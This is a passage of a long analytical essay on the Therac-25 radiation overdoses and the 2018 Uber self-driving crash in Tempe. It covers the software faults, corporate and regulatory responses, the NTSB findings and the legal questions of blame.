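AECL sent two engineers, who spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL said it knew of no other overdoses. Its engineers suggested the hospital might have an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm ruled that out, and the hospital started using the machine again on April 7.

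Four days later the same operator made the same correction while treating Verdon Kidd, a bus driver with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and she heard him moaning for help over the repaired intercom. Kidd said he had seen a flash of light and heard a sound like frying eggs.

Hager took the machine out of service and told AECL. He and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done, repeated her keystrokes until they produced Malfunction 54. They found that the malfunction depended on how fast she edited the prescription. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the fault, Hager explained that the engineer had to type faster. AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

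The program ran several tasks at the same time, and they communicated by reading and changing shared values in memory. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the fault from AECL's description to the FDA. In simplified form, it worked like this:

1. The operator enters "x" and moves to the bottom of the screen. The program marks data entry as complete.
2. One task reads the mode, looks up the beam settings for X-rays and begins setting several magnets that steer the beam. This takes about eight seconds.
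3. The operator goes back, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds are over.
4. The program should notice the change while it waits for the magnets. But it looks for changes only while a certain flag is on, and it turns that flag off after the first of several short waits. It misses any later edit.
5. A different task reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
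6. The magnets finish. Because data entry is already marked as complete, the program goes on to the next stage without looking up the beam settings again.

The screen and the turntable were now set for electrons, but the beam still had the settings for X-rays. The program did not check whether the beam settings matched the turntable position. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition because the result depends on which of several overlapping events finishes first.

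The fault was more likely to affect an experienced operator than a beginner, because a slow typist would take more than eight seconds. It also produced a misleadingly low dose reading, because the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the radiation detectors. The operator therefore had evidence that Cox had received too little radiation and good reason to press "P".

The Therac-20 contained the same fault but did not injure anyone. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students started using it. He found that their unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the fault, but the machine's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. This is strong evidence that the programming mistake would not have killed anybody at Tyler if AECL had kept those circuits in the Therac-25.

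### The one-byte counter at Yakima

On January 17, 1987, an operator at Yakima was preparing a man for an X-ray treatment. The operator put the turntable in the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it to the X-ray position. The screen showed the beam was ready. When the operator turned the beam on, the machine ran for five or six seconds, registered no dose and paused. He pressed "P", and it paused again. The patient told him his chest was burning.

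The hospital reported the accident, and four days later the burn had formed stripes like those on the woman's hip. This time AECL did not say that an overdose was impossible. It warned other hospitals to check the turntable by eye, spent a week testing the hardware and then found a second software fault.

Until the machine was ready, the program repeatedly ran a routine called Set-Up Test, which added 1 to a value called Class3 each time. Another part of the program checked the turntable's position and blocked the beam if the position was wrong, but the program skipped this check whenever Class3 was zero.

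The programmer had stored Class3 in one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 therefore returned it to zero, much as a car's odometer goes back to zeros after its highest number. Starting from zero, the sequence was:

| Pass through Set-Up Test | Value of Class3 | Turntable check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Runs |
| 2 | 2 | Runs |
| 255 | 255 | Runs |
| 256 | 0 | Skipped |
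| 257 | 1 | Runs |
| 512 | 0 | Skipped |

Set-Up Test ran several hundred times in an ordinary setup, so the value could easily reach zero at least once. The overdose happened because the operator gave the "set" command at exactly the moment the value was zero. The beam came on at full energy while the turntable was still in the field-light position, with only a mirror in the beam's path.

The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once in each cycle, the program would have skipped the check for about a tenth of a second every 26 seconds. An operator who pressed "set" at a random moment would have had about a 1 in 256 chance of pressing it during that interval. The fault could escape testing at those odds, but they are far too high for a machine that treats hundreds of patients.

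AECL made a simple repair, changing the program to set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass so that it could not return to zero by counting.

Rose writes that this fault also caused the Hamilton overdose and the first one at Yakima. The similar injuries make this plausible, and an FDA official thought it was probably true of Hamilton. But Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can determine which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses. The program had so many weaknesses that an undiscovered fault could have caused them.

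### Blame moves to AECL's design process

At first, doctors and hospital staff suspected that the patients' disease, normal reactions to treatment or a heating pad had caused the injuries. AECL then blamed a switch for the accident at Hamilton and suggested an electrical problem at Tyler. Hager's work in April 1986 made it impossible to keep treating the software as safe. The next dispute was over whether correcting individual mistakes was enough.

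On April 15 AECL told hospitals to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and tape over its contacts. On May 2 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a corrective-action plan. It objected that AECL's letter had not described the defect or the danger to patients. AECL's first plan, in June, included a fix for the Tyler fault and a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

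The FDA also asked how AECL had developed and tested the program. AECL answered in September that "no single test plan and report exists for the software". An FDA reviewer complained about an apparent lack of specifications and quality assurance. AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

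AECL was still revising the plan when the second Yakima patient received his overdose. On February 10, 1987, the FDA again declared the machine defective and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. Canada's regulator did the same. The FDA now wanted a hardware interlock on the turntable as well as the software corrections, because it doubted that anyone could find every fault in the program.

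The regulators bear some responsibility for this delay. AECL's own quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the January overdose, but hospitals had not yet received them. But Gordon Symonds, a physicist with Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau, told Rose that banning the machines would have meant telling patients they could not have their treatment.

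The bureau had already asked AECL in November 1985 to add an independent device to confirm the turntable's position, and to require a full reset after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL did neither, although it reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. A full reset would probably have spared Cox his second exposure. The turntable device might have prevented the January 1987 overdose, but it probably would not have prevented Cox's or Kidd's first exposure, because the turntable was where the screen indicated it should be.

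Hospital physicists did much of the work to get the machine fixed. They formed a user group, exchanged information that AECL had not given them, and in some cases added their own safety devices. AECL called one hospital's interlock redundant. In March 1987 the physicists met AECL and the regulators in Toronto and insisted on hardware protection regardless of any software changes.

The final plan, dated July 21, 1987, included an independent shutdown circuit, turntable interlocks, clearer error messages and more than 20 other software changes. Rose reports that Yakima physicist David Judd and an AECL representative then tried to cause an accident. They disconnected safety devices one at a time and reloaded the old software, but the circuit that monitored each pulse still shut off the beam. By 1994 the repaired machines had treated patients for years without another accident.

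### How many patients died

The overdoses clearly caused two deaths and probably caused a third, at least in part. The table combines medical details from Leveson and Turner with the names and later history from Rose's article.

| Patient | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Did the overdose cause death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katie Yarborough, Marietta | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm; died in a road accident in 1990 | No |
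| Woman, Hamilton | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November 1985; would have needed a hip replacement | No |
| Woman, Yakima | Unknown, but less than the 1987 patient's | Needed skin grafts; alive with a minor disability in 1993 | No |
| Ray Cox, Tyler | 16,500–25,000 | Became paralysed and died after five months | Yes |
| Verdon Kidd, Tyler | About 25,000 in AECL's simulation | Died after three weeks with radiation damage to his brain | Yes |
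| Man, Yakima | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April 1987; already had terminal cancer | Probably contributed |

The doses are rough, because hospitals got very different results when they simulated the faults on different machines.

Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) counts four deaths. That total probably includes the Hamilton patient, who died a few months after her overdose but whose autopsy gave cancer as the cause. Rose also seems to count her, calling the Tyler accidents "two more deaths", although the same article says she died of cancer. The second Yakima patient is the hardest to classify. Leveson and Turner attribute his death to complications related to the overdose, while his family's lawsuit claimed that he died sooner than he otherwise would have. Including him raises the count from two to three and treats hastening a death as causing it, which seems reasonable.

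### Leveson and Turner's case against a single cause

Leveson and Turner had no official inquiry to rely on, so they worked from FDA files, letters and depositions, and looked for a second source for the more important facts. But many of the documents were not public, so readers could not check them.

Settlements also kept some facts hidden. Yarborough's lawyer told Rose that AECL gave little information until he tried to question its employees under oath, and then it settled. Lawyers in another case wanted to question the programmer, who had left AECL in 1986, but that suit also settled before they could. Leveson and Turner could learn nothing about the programmer's training or experience.

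Their account calls for some caution. According to Rose, Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. Officials from the American and Canadian regulators also reviewed drafts of the article, which calls the FDA's response "impressive". AECL said the article was inaccurate in places and gave the company too little credit for responding quickly. This objection is hard to take seriously without more detail, because AECL refused to identify any errors and its statement covered only 1986 to 1988, after three of the six overdoses had happened.

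Leveson and Turner criticised earlier accounts for blaming only a software error. They argued that complex programs always contain more mistakes. If a mistake in the program was the whole cause, preventing another accident would require either perfect software or none. A better approach is to assume that the software will sometimes fail and to make sure that no single failure can kill anyone. The harmless fault in the Therac-20 and Judd's tests at Yakima both support this.

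They thought blaming "human error" was equally unhelpful, because people are behind almost every cause. Somebody designed the machine, decided how to test it and answered the hospitals' letters. The operators followed normal practice but had misleading information. The programmer made serious mistakes, but AECL let one person write safety-critical software with little documentation, removed the hardware that could have caught those mistakes, and did not follow up the first reports of injuries.

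A long list of causes can leave nobody responsible, a problem the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has discussed using the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner said that they did not want to criticise AECL or anyone else. But the main factors they listed were largely under AECL's control: poor follow-up of accident reports, too much confidence in software, weak engineering practices and unrealistic risk estimates. Their evidence therefore supports putting most of the blame on the company, even though they were more interested in preventing the next accident.

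### Which rules came from the Therac-25?

The clearest regulatory results were the demands that American and Canadian regulators made of AECL between 1985 and 1987, which applied to only one model. The FDA put the recall that followed the Hamilton overdose in Class II, but eventually classed the Therac-25 recall as Class I, its most serious category. According to Rose, the malfunctions later led the FDA to ban all medical equipment from Theratronics, the successor to AECL's medical division, starting July 19, 1991, although the company no longer made this kind of machine. The FDA lifted part of the ban that year and told the company informally in April 1994 that it would lift the rest.

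The FDA had not tested the Therac-25 before hospitals began using it. The manufacturer, AECL, only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. According to the Online Ethics Center, 94% of medical devices reached the American market this way in 1984. Comparing the Therac-25 with earlier machines was a poor guide to its safety because it lacked some of their hardware protection.

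American rules at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Congress extended the duty to hospitals and other health-care facilities in 1990. That closed a gap the Therac-25 had exposed, since the Marietta clinic did not have to tell the FDA about Yarborough. But Congress also had evidence of a much wider problem, which would have justified the law even without the Therac-25. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified in November 1989 that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any year. Leveson and Turner cite another GAO finding, that the FDA learned of less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

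The accidents' influence on software rules is harder to trace. Rose wrote in 1994 that the FDA required software documentation for new medical products "as a result of" the accidents, and that they were also part of the reason for international software safety standards due in 1995. The timing fits, since by September 1988 the FDA had drafted a guide for staff who reviewed computer-controlled devices, and its reviewers had recently spent months asking AECL for specifications and test plans. But Rose does not quote an FDA document that gives the accidents as the reason, and the agency was also under broader pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *House Study Exposes Bad Software* (1989) reported on a congressional study that found the FDA and other agencies poorly equipped to test the software in the systems they regulated.

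The Therac-25 has a weaker connection to design controls, which the FDA added to its manufacturing rules in 1996. These controls require companies to plan, review, test and document a device's design. They were meant to prevent failures like AECL's missing test plan, but that does not show that the Therac-25 led the FDA to add them.

The FDA announced a draft of its general software guidance in *General Principles of Software Validation; Draft Guidance; Availability* (1997) and issued the final version in 2002. To explain the need for it, the FDA cited 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. All of those recalls came after the Therac-25 was fixed. The accidents may have made officials take software more seriously, but the FDA's stated reason for the guidance was the large number of later failures.

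The guidance still exists, though the rules around it have changed. On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality requirements for device manufacturers with an international standard, ISO 13485, which it considers substantially similar. A newer guidance document has also replaced the original guidance's section on software that companies use in production and quality control.

A text from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, cites the Therac-25 as a lesson that the industry had not fully learned. It reports that recalls of devices containing software rose from 118 in 1999 to 273 in 2005. More devices contained software by then, so the increase does not show that the software was getting worse.

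Leveson (2017) was also pessimistic in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents. Radiation overdoses were still happening, and hospitals and manufacturers often blamed operators who had been unable to see or respond to an error message. Leveson praised the FDA's original response but called its later follow-through "weak" and complained that the agency emphasized reporting accidents more than preventing them.

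In the retrospective, Leveson also warns against drawing too many lessons from the two famous programming mistakes. In most software-related accidents, she writes, the program does what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing or failed to anticipate a situation. More careful coding would not prevent those accidents. Leveson gives no figures, but her claim is consistent with the factory cases in which robots killed people while following their programs.

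Leveson was especially critical of companies that used calculated probabilities to argue that an accident could not happen, as AECL had done at Yakima. She recommended instead the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify, such as measurements and test results. The navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and had not lost one covered by it since. The programme made other changes too, so its record can't show how much this rule contributed. But a similar rule would have stopped AECL from telling hospitals that the Therac-25 was 100,000 times safer.

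## Safety-board investigation: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

The investigators of Elaine Herzberg's death had recordings, whereas Leveson and Turner had to work out much of what the Therac-25's software had done from letters and testimony. Uber's test car stored what its sensors detected, how its software classified the signals and what it planned to do next, and a camera filmed the safety operator. Uber supplied most of this data, and the NTSB checked the car's movements against separate recorders that Volvo had built into it. Few people dispute what the car did in the six seconds before the crash, but they disagree about which of the many failures should count as the main one.

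### From detection to impact

Shortly before 10 p.m., the car, a Volvo XC90, was going north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing on foot from the median on the car's left, at a point with no crosswalk. The car could sense her with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classed as "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

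| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
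| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It couldn't detect movement from a single position, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no record of movement. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel up the road with the traffic, because it assigned that goal to anything it classified as a vehicle or bicycle.

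The automated driving system classified Herzberg as a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact and generated a path around her to the right. She was walking in that direction, and three tenths of a second later the path was no longer usable.

According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and respond to pedestrians outside marked crosswalks. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical papers behind the final report, describes a narrower gap. The software could classify people as pedestrians, but it did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. The final report also links this failure to the absence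 of a crosswalk, but does not explain how the location would have affected the classification.

Keeping Herzberg's earlier positions would probably have helped however the software classified her, because a series of positions shows which way something is heading. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash, it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking in time. This is weak evidence about the new software's general safety, because Uber had revised it after studying this crash.

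### How much time the software had

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 108 metres away at a speed of 43 mph (19.2 metres per second). Its software began treating her as a danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was about 23 metres away. Uber let the software brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car needed about 26 metres to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). It had about four times that distance when it detected her, but was about three metres short by the time the software treated her as a danger.

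Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second, which reduced the margin for stopping. Reaching full permitted braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, increasing the stopping distance to about 39 metres. To stop the car within these limits, the software had to recognise the danger about two seconds before impact. It still had more than three seconds after the first detection to do so.

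A sensor with a longer range would probably not have saved the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, because the software would only have started changing its classification of her sooner. The failure was in how the software classified what it detected and how Uber allowed it to respond.

Uber had limited how the car responded to emergencies because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator. After the pause, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the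 alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car therefore braked least when a collision had become unavoidable. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph if the full force had been available at once. Because Uber limited how quickly the braking force could build up, the impact speed would have been about 34 mph, so removing the one-second pause alone would have achieved fairly little. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed braking to soften an impact, and quadrupled the build-up limit. Together, these changes would have cut the impact speed to about 22 mph. These are rough calculations that leave out any delay in the brakes themselves.

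### The Volvo brake that Uber switched off

The XC90 came with Volvo's own system for warning the driver about pedestrians and braking automatically, but it shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

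Volvo simulated the crash with its automatic braking on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path and walking speed. Even if the driver did nothing, the braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop.

Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system was meant to protect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed at the time. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result when it drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle on a test track. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. An ordinary XC90 would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg, or at least hit her much more slowly.

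AECL had made a similar choice when it left the Therac-20's hardware protection out of the Therac-25. Uber kept one other safeguard, the person in the driver's seat, but switching off the Volvo's automatic braking made that person's attention more important than it would be in an ordinary new car. The conflict between Uber's system and Volvo's was solvable. By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority.

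### What the safety operator was doing

The operator was Rafaela Vasquez, whom the board's report does not name. Before the drive, the camera filmed her taking a phone from a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, out of frame. Streaming records show that her account played a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, including 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest look came one loop earlier, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. It lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car to travel a third of a mile at 45 mph. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

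Vasquez told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events. But the tablet's data show that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. *Death By Uber 4*, Green's critique of the investigation, reports another explanation, that she was using the messaging app Slack for work. If so, Uber would bear more of the responsibility for her distraction. But she had said that her company phone was on the passenger seat, and the camera shows her looking at where she had put her own phone. The streaming records can't prove that she was watching the show, but together with the video they make it very likely.

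According to the NTSB, an attentive operator could have stopped the car in time, with two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The sensors first detected Herzberg while the car was still on a curve, where drivers mostly watch their own lane, so the board did not assume that the operator would have seen her that early. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres away. On that road the brakes could slow the car at about 9 metres per second squared, more than Uber's software was allowed to use. The board calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

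The board seems to have started with the time to impact and subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop. This is cautious, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Calculating from the distances instead gives about 2.6 and 4.3 seconds.

The evidence on visibility is mixed. Herzberg appears on the car's video only two seconds before impact, but investigators who went to the road at the same hour found it much brighter than the recording suggests. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres, but the officer was going 5 mph and knew that someone would be there.

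Green argues that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg too. That is plausible, especially since an operator also has to decide whether the car is about to brake by itself. It is also consistent with the board's finding, because the board said only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

### Uber's supervision of its operators

Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that did this, and operators told investigators they routinely met such pedestrians while testing. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Yet Uber left this hazard out of the software's list of goals and relied on the operator to deal with it.

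Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, saying that the new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more test cars. If two people each look away a third of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away only a ninth of the time. The real benefit of a second person might be larger, since people are less likely to stream a show at work when a colleague is sitting beside them.

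Uber also had a camera pointing at every operator but rarely checked the footage. Its Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The true number was probably higher. Uber's policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the others. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed her footage. She had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

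According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving unit had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. Its list of company values included "We do the right thing. Period." The head of operations also acted as safety manager, but had no experience in safety management.

Some criticism of Uber is less convincing. The board objected that operators did not sign the phone policy separately, but Vasquez had signed a general promise to follow company rules, her training had covered the policy, and posters near the drivers' lounge repeated it, so a second signature would probably have changed nothing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber admitted it had never done any drug checks. But the operations report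 says Uber did test some new employees and stopped after May 2017, shortly before it trained Vasquez.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber set up a separate safety department and limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

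### The probable cause and its order

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The board also listed two "further factors", Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

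The 19 findings behind this statement have a different emphasis. By a rough count, 11 concern Uber (including three about improvements it made after the crash), three concern government oversight, two concern Vasquez and one concerns Herzberg. The other two rule out other explanations, such as a mechanical fault.

Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, also emphasised the company's role. Opening the meeting on November 19, 2019, he called the actions of the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", which he identified as Uber's safety culture, IndustryWeek reported. Transport Topics quotes him as saying the crash was "not only about" Uber's test drive in Arizona. Yet the members approved the probable cause 3–0, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings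 and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019) adds that they made no amendments. Sumwalt's written testimony to a Senate committee the next day, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), listed the causes in the same order.

Sumwalt's remarks and the probable cause are compatible if the board listed the failures by how close each was to the collision. The board found that Uber's safety culture contributed to "the vehicle operator's extended distraction," the failure it listed first. An association of city transportation officials, NACTO, praised the board's "focus on the systemic causes" of Herzberg's death in a statement headed *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards*.

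### Was a predictable lapse a personal failure?

Green agrees with almost all of the board's analysis but calls its conclusion "nothing short of astonishing". The board accepted that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine for rare failures, and Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Green argues that Vasquez's circumstances made her inattention inevitable, and that the main responsibility lies with those who created the circumstances or had a better chance to prevent the death. Uber had years and large resources to prepare for such a lapse. Green also thinks that Herzberg could have waited for a gap in the traffic and that her behaviour was probably the major cause. Green's argument about Vasquez resembles the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, but Green is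 much harder on the pedestrian.

There is good evidence that Uber should have expected operators to lose attention. The board cited decades of research on automation complacency, in settings from air traffic control to shipping. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla that was partly driving itself, the board had asked carmakers to develop better ways of detecting inattentive drivers. Uber had also caught its own operators using phones.

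But "inevitable" is too strong a word for what Vasquez did. Nobody can watch a quiet road perfectly for hours, and an operator whose mind wandered for a few seconds would have a strong excuse. Vasquez set up a phone before the drive, when she could have left it in the backpack, and looked down for a third of the time the car was moving. The board called her 26.5-second look a "clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction", which seems right.

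The board's published glance analysis covers only this trip, although Uber had cameras in its other cars. It therefore doesn't show how often other operators looked away on the same loop. Her conduct would look like a product of the job if most of them did so a third of the time, and more like a personal choice if they rarely did.

The board put Vasquez first mainly because an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But this does not distinguish her from Uber or Herzberg. The crash would probably also have been avoided or less severe if Uber had left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, and it would certainly not have happened if Herzberg had waited to cross.

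The board does not define "probable cause" in the report. Green suggests that the board follows a convention from early aviation safety, which Green traces to the American official Jerome Lederer. Under this convention, the cause nearest to the accident is the probable cause, and more remote ones are contributing factors. That would explain why the board ranked the operator's role ahead of that of Uber's managers, but Green points out that it can't explain why the board ranked her role ahead of Herzberg's, since Herzberg was also there in the final seconds.

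A better argument for the board's order is that Uber had designed the test so that the operator was the final safeguard, and she knew this was her job. Herzberg had no such role. Still, an investigator could equally have named Uber's reliance on a single unsupervised operator as the probable cause and listed the operator's distraction as a contributing factor. The evidence and most of the safety advice would be the same. The main difference would be whom the public blames, and the board says it does not assign blame.

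In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, showed how the two views can fit together. He asked why anyone would look at a phone so often while supervising a test car, and pointed to the 73 uneventful trips. He saw the same complacency in Uber's decision to remove the second operator because "everything was going so well". Landsberg also criticised the federal road-safety regulator for offering only voluntary guidance. The board found the regulator's process for reviewing developers' safety reports inadequate, but its statement of probable cause includes Arizona's transportation department and not the regulator.

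### Questions for the courts

Safety-board investigators can establish the sequence of events very precisely, test what would have happened if one thing had been different, and get information that a private researcher could not. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were formal parties to the Tempe investigation, and Noah Zych, a senior Uber manager, was a member of the groups that compiled the automation and operations reports. Companies know their own systems best, but making them parties also lets a firm with much at stake help to assemble the facts. Federal investigators chaired both groups, however, and could compare Uber's account with data from Volvo and the police, whereas in Payne's case the robot's manufacturer and his employer had written the main account of the accident themselves.

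The board judged Uber mainly against good practice in safety management rather than a legal standard. Uber broke no federal rule by switching off Volvo's automatic braking, because no rule required it. Arizona let companies test a car with a person inside without applying first. A civil court would have to decide whether Uber had nonetheless been careless, and the parties could not use the board's report as evidence.

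Herzberg's share of the responsibility is also less clear than the probable cause suggests. A blood test found a high level of methamphetamine, but the board found only that her crossing was "possibly" due to drug use. It could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down. Nobody tested Vasquez's blood, because a police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no reason to. Arizona law required Herzberg to give way outside a crosswalk, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians. The median had signs against crossing, but it also had a brick pattern that looked like a path. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash, but the board did not list the road's design as a factor.

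One legal difficulty in Vasquez's case was whether she was driving. Arizona bars people from watching video while "driving a motor vehicle", and Uber's software was steering. Sumwalt told the Senate that it may not be obvious whether the computer, the human or both control a test car. A criminal court would also have to consider her state of mind, which video of her eyes can only suggest. In March 2019, eight months before the board published its findings about Uber, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable.

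## Trials and road rules after automated-driving deaths

Polk (2019), the county attorney for Yavapai County, Arizona, cleared Uber in a short letter without giving reasons. After what Polk described as a very thorough review, the letter concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The crash had happened in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had passed the case on because they had previously worked with Uber. Clearing the company removed this conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County for a decision about charging anyone else.

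This arrangement made it hard to revisit the decision about Uber. If Maricopa prosecutors had wanted to reconsider the company after the NTSB criticised its safety culture, they would have faced the same conflict of interest.

Polk also thought the video of the collision probably did not show accurately what had happened. The letter recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when. This was sensible, but it meant the rest of the investigation was about Vasquez.

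A criminal case against Uber would have had some basis, but it would have been difficult. In Arizona, a company can commit a crime if its directors or senior managers authorise it or recklessly tolerate it. Uber knew that some operators broke its phone rule and still rarely checked the camera footage, which looks like tolerance, but it had dismissed or retrained those it caught. A prosecutor could reasonably have concluded that a jury would not convict, though Polk's letter does not show whether that was the reasoning.

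Streetsblog California (2019), a site that campaigns for safer streets, took the decision not to prosecute the company as a signal that technology companies would not be punished for "egregious risks". That is a fair worry, though the decision sets no legal precedent.

### Uber's settlement and the charge against Vasquez

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on terms that neither side disclosed. Unlike Ford in the Williams case, Uber had no protection under the exclusive-remedy rule, because Herzberg was not its employee.

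Uber also had little to gain from blaming Vasquez in a civil court, because an employer generally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work. If a jury had put 40% of the fault on Vasquez, 40% on Uber and 20% on Herzberg, Uber would probably have owed 80% of the damages. A civil court therefore had less need than a criminal one to choose between the operator and the company.

In 2020 Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Streetsblog NYC's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety advocates thought the case was too narrow and that the employer, the carmaker and the designers of the road should also have been held responsible.

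Negligent homicide in Arizona means causing a death through criminal negligence, which is defined as failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk when that failure departs grossly from what a reasonable person would have done. The streaming records and camera footage gave the prosecution strong evidence of such a failure.

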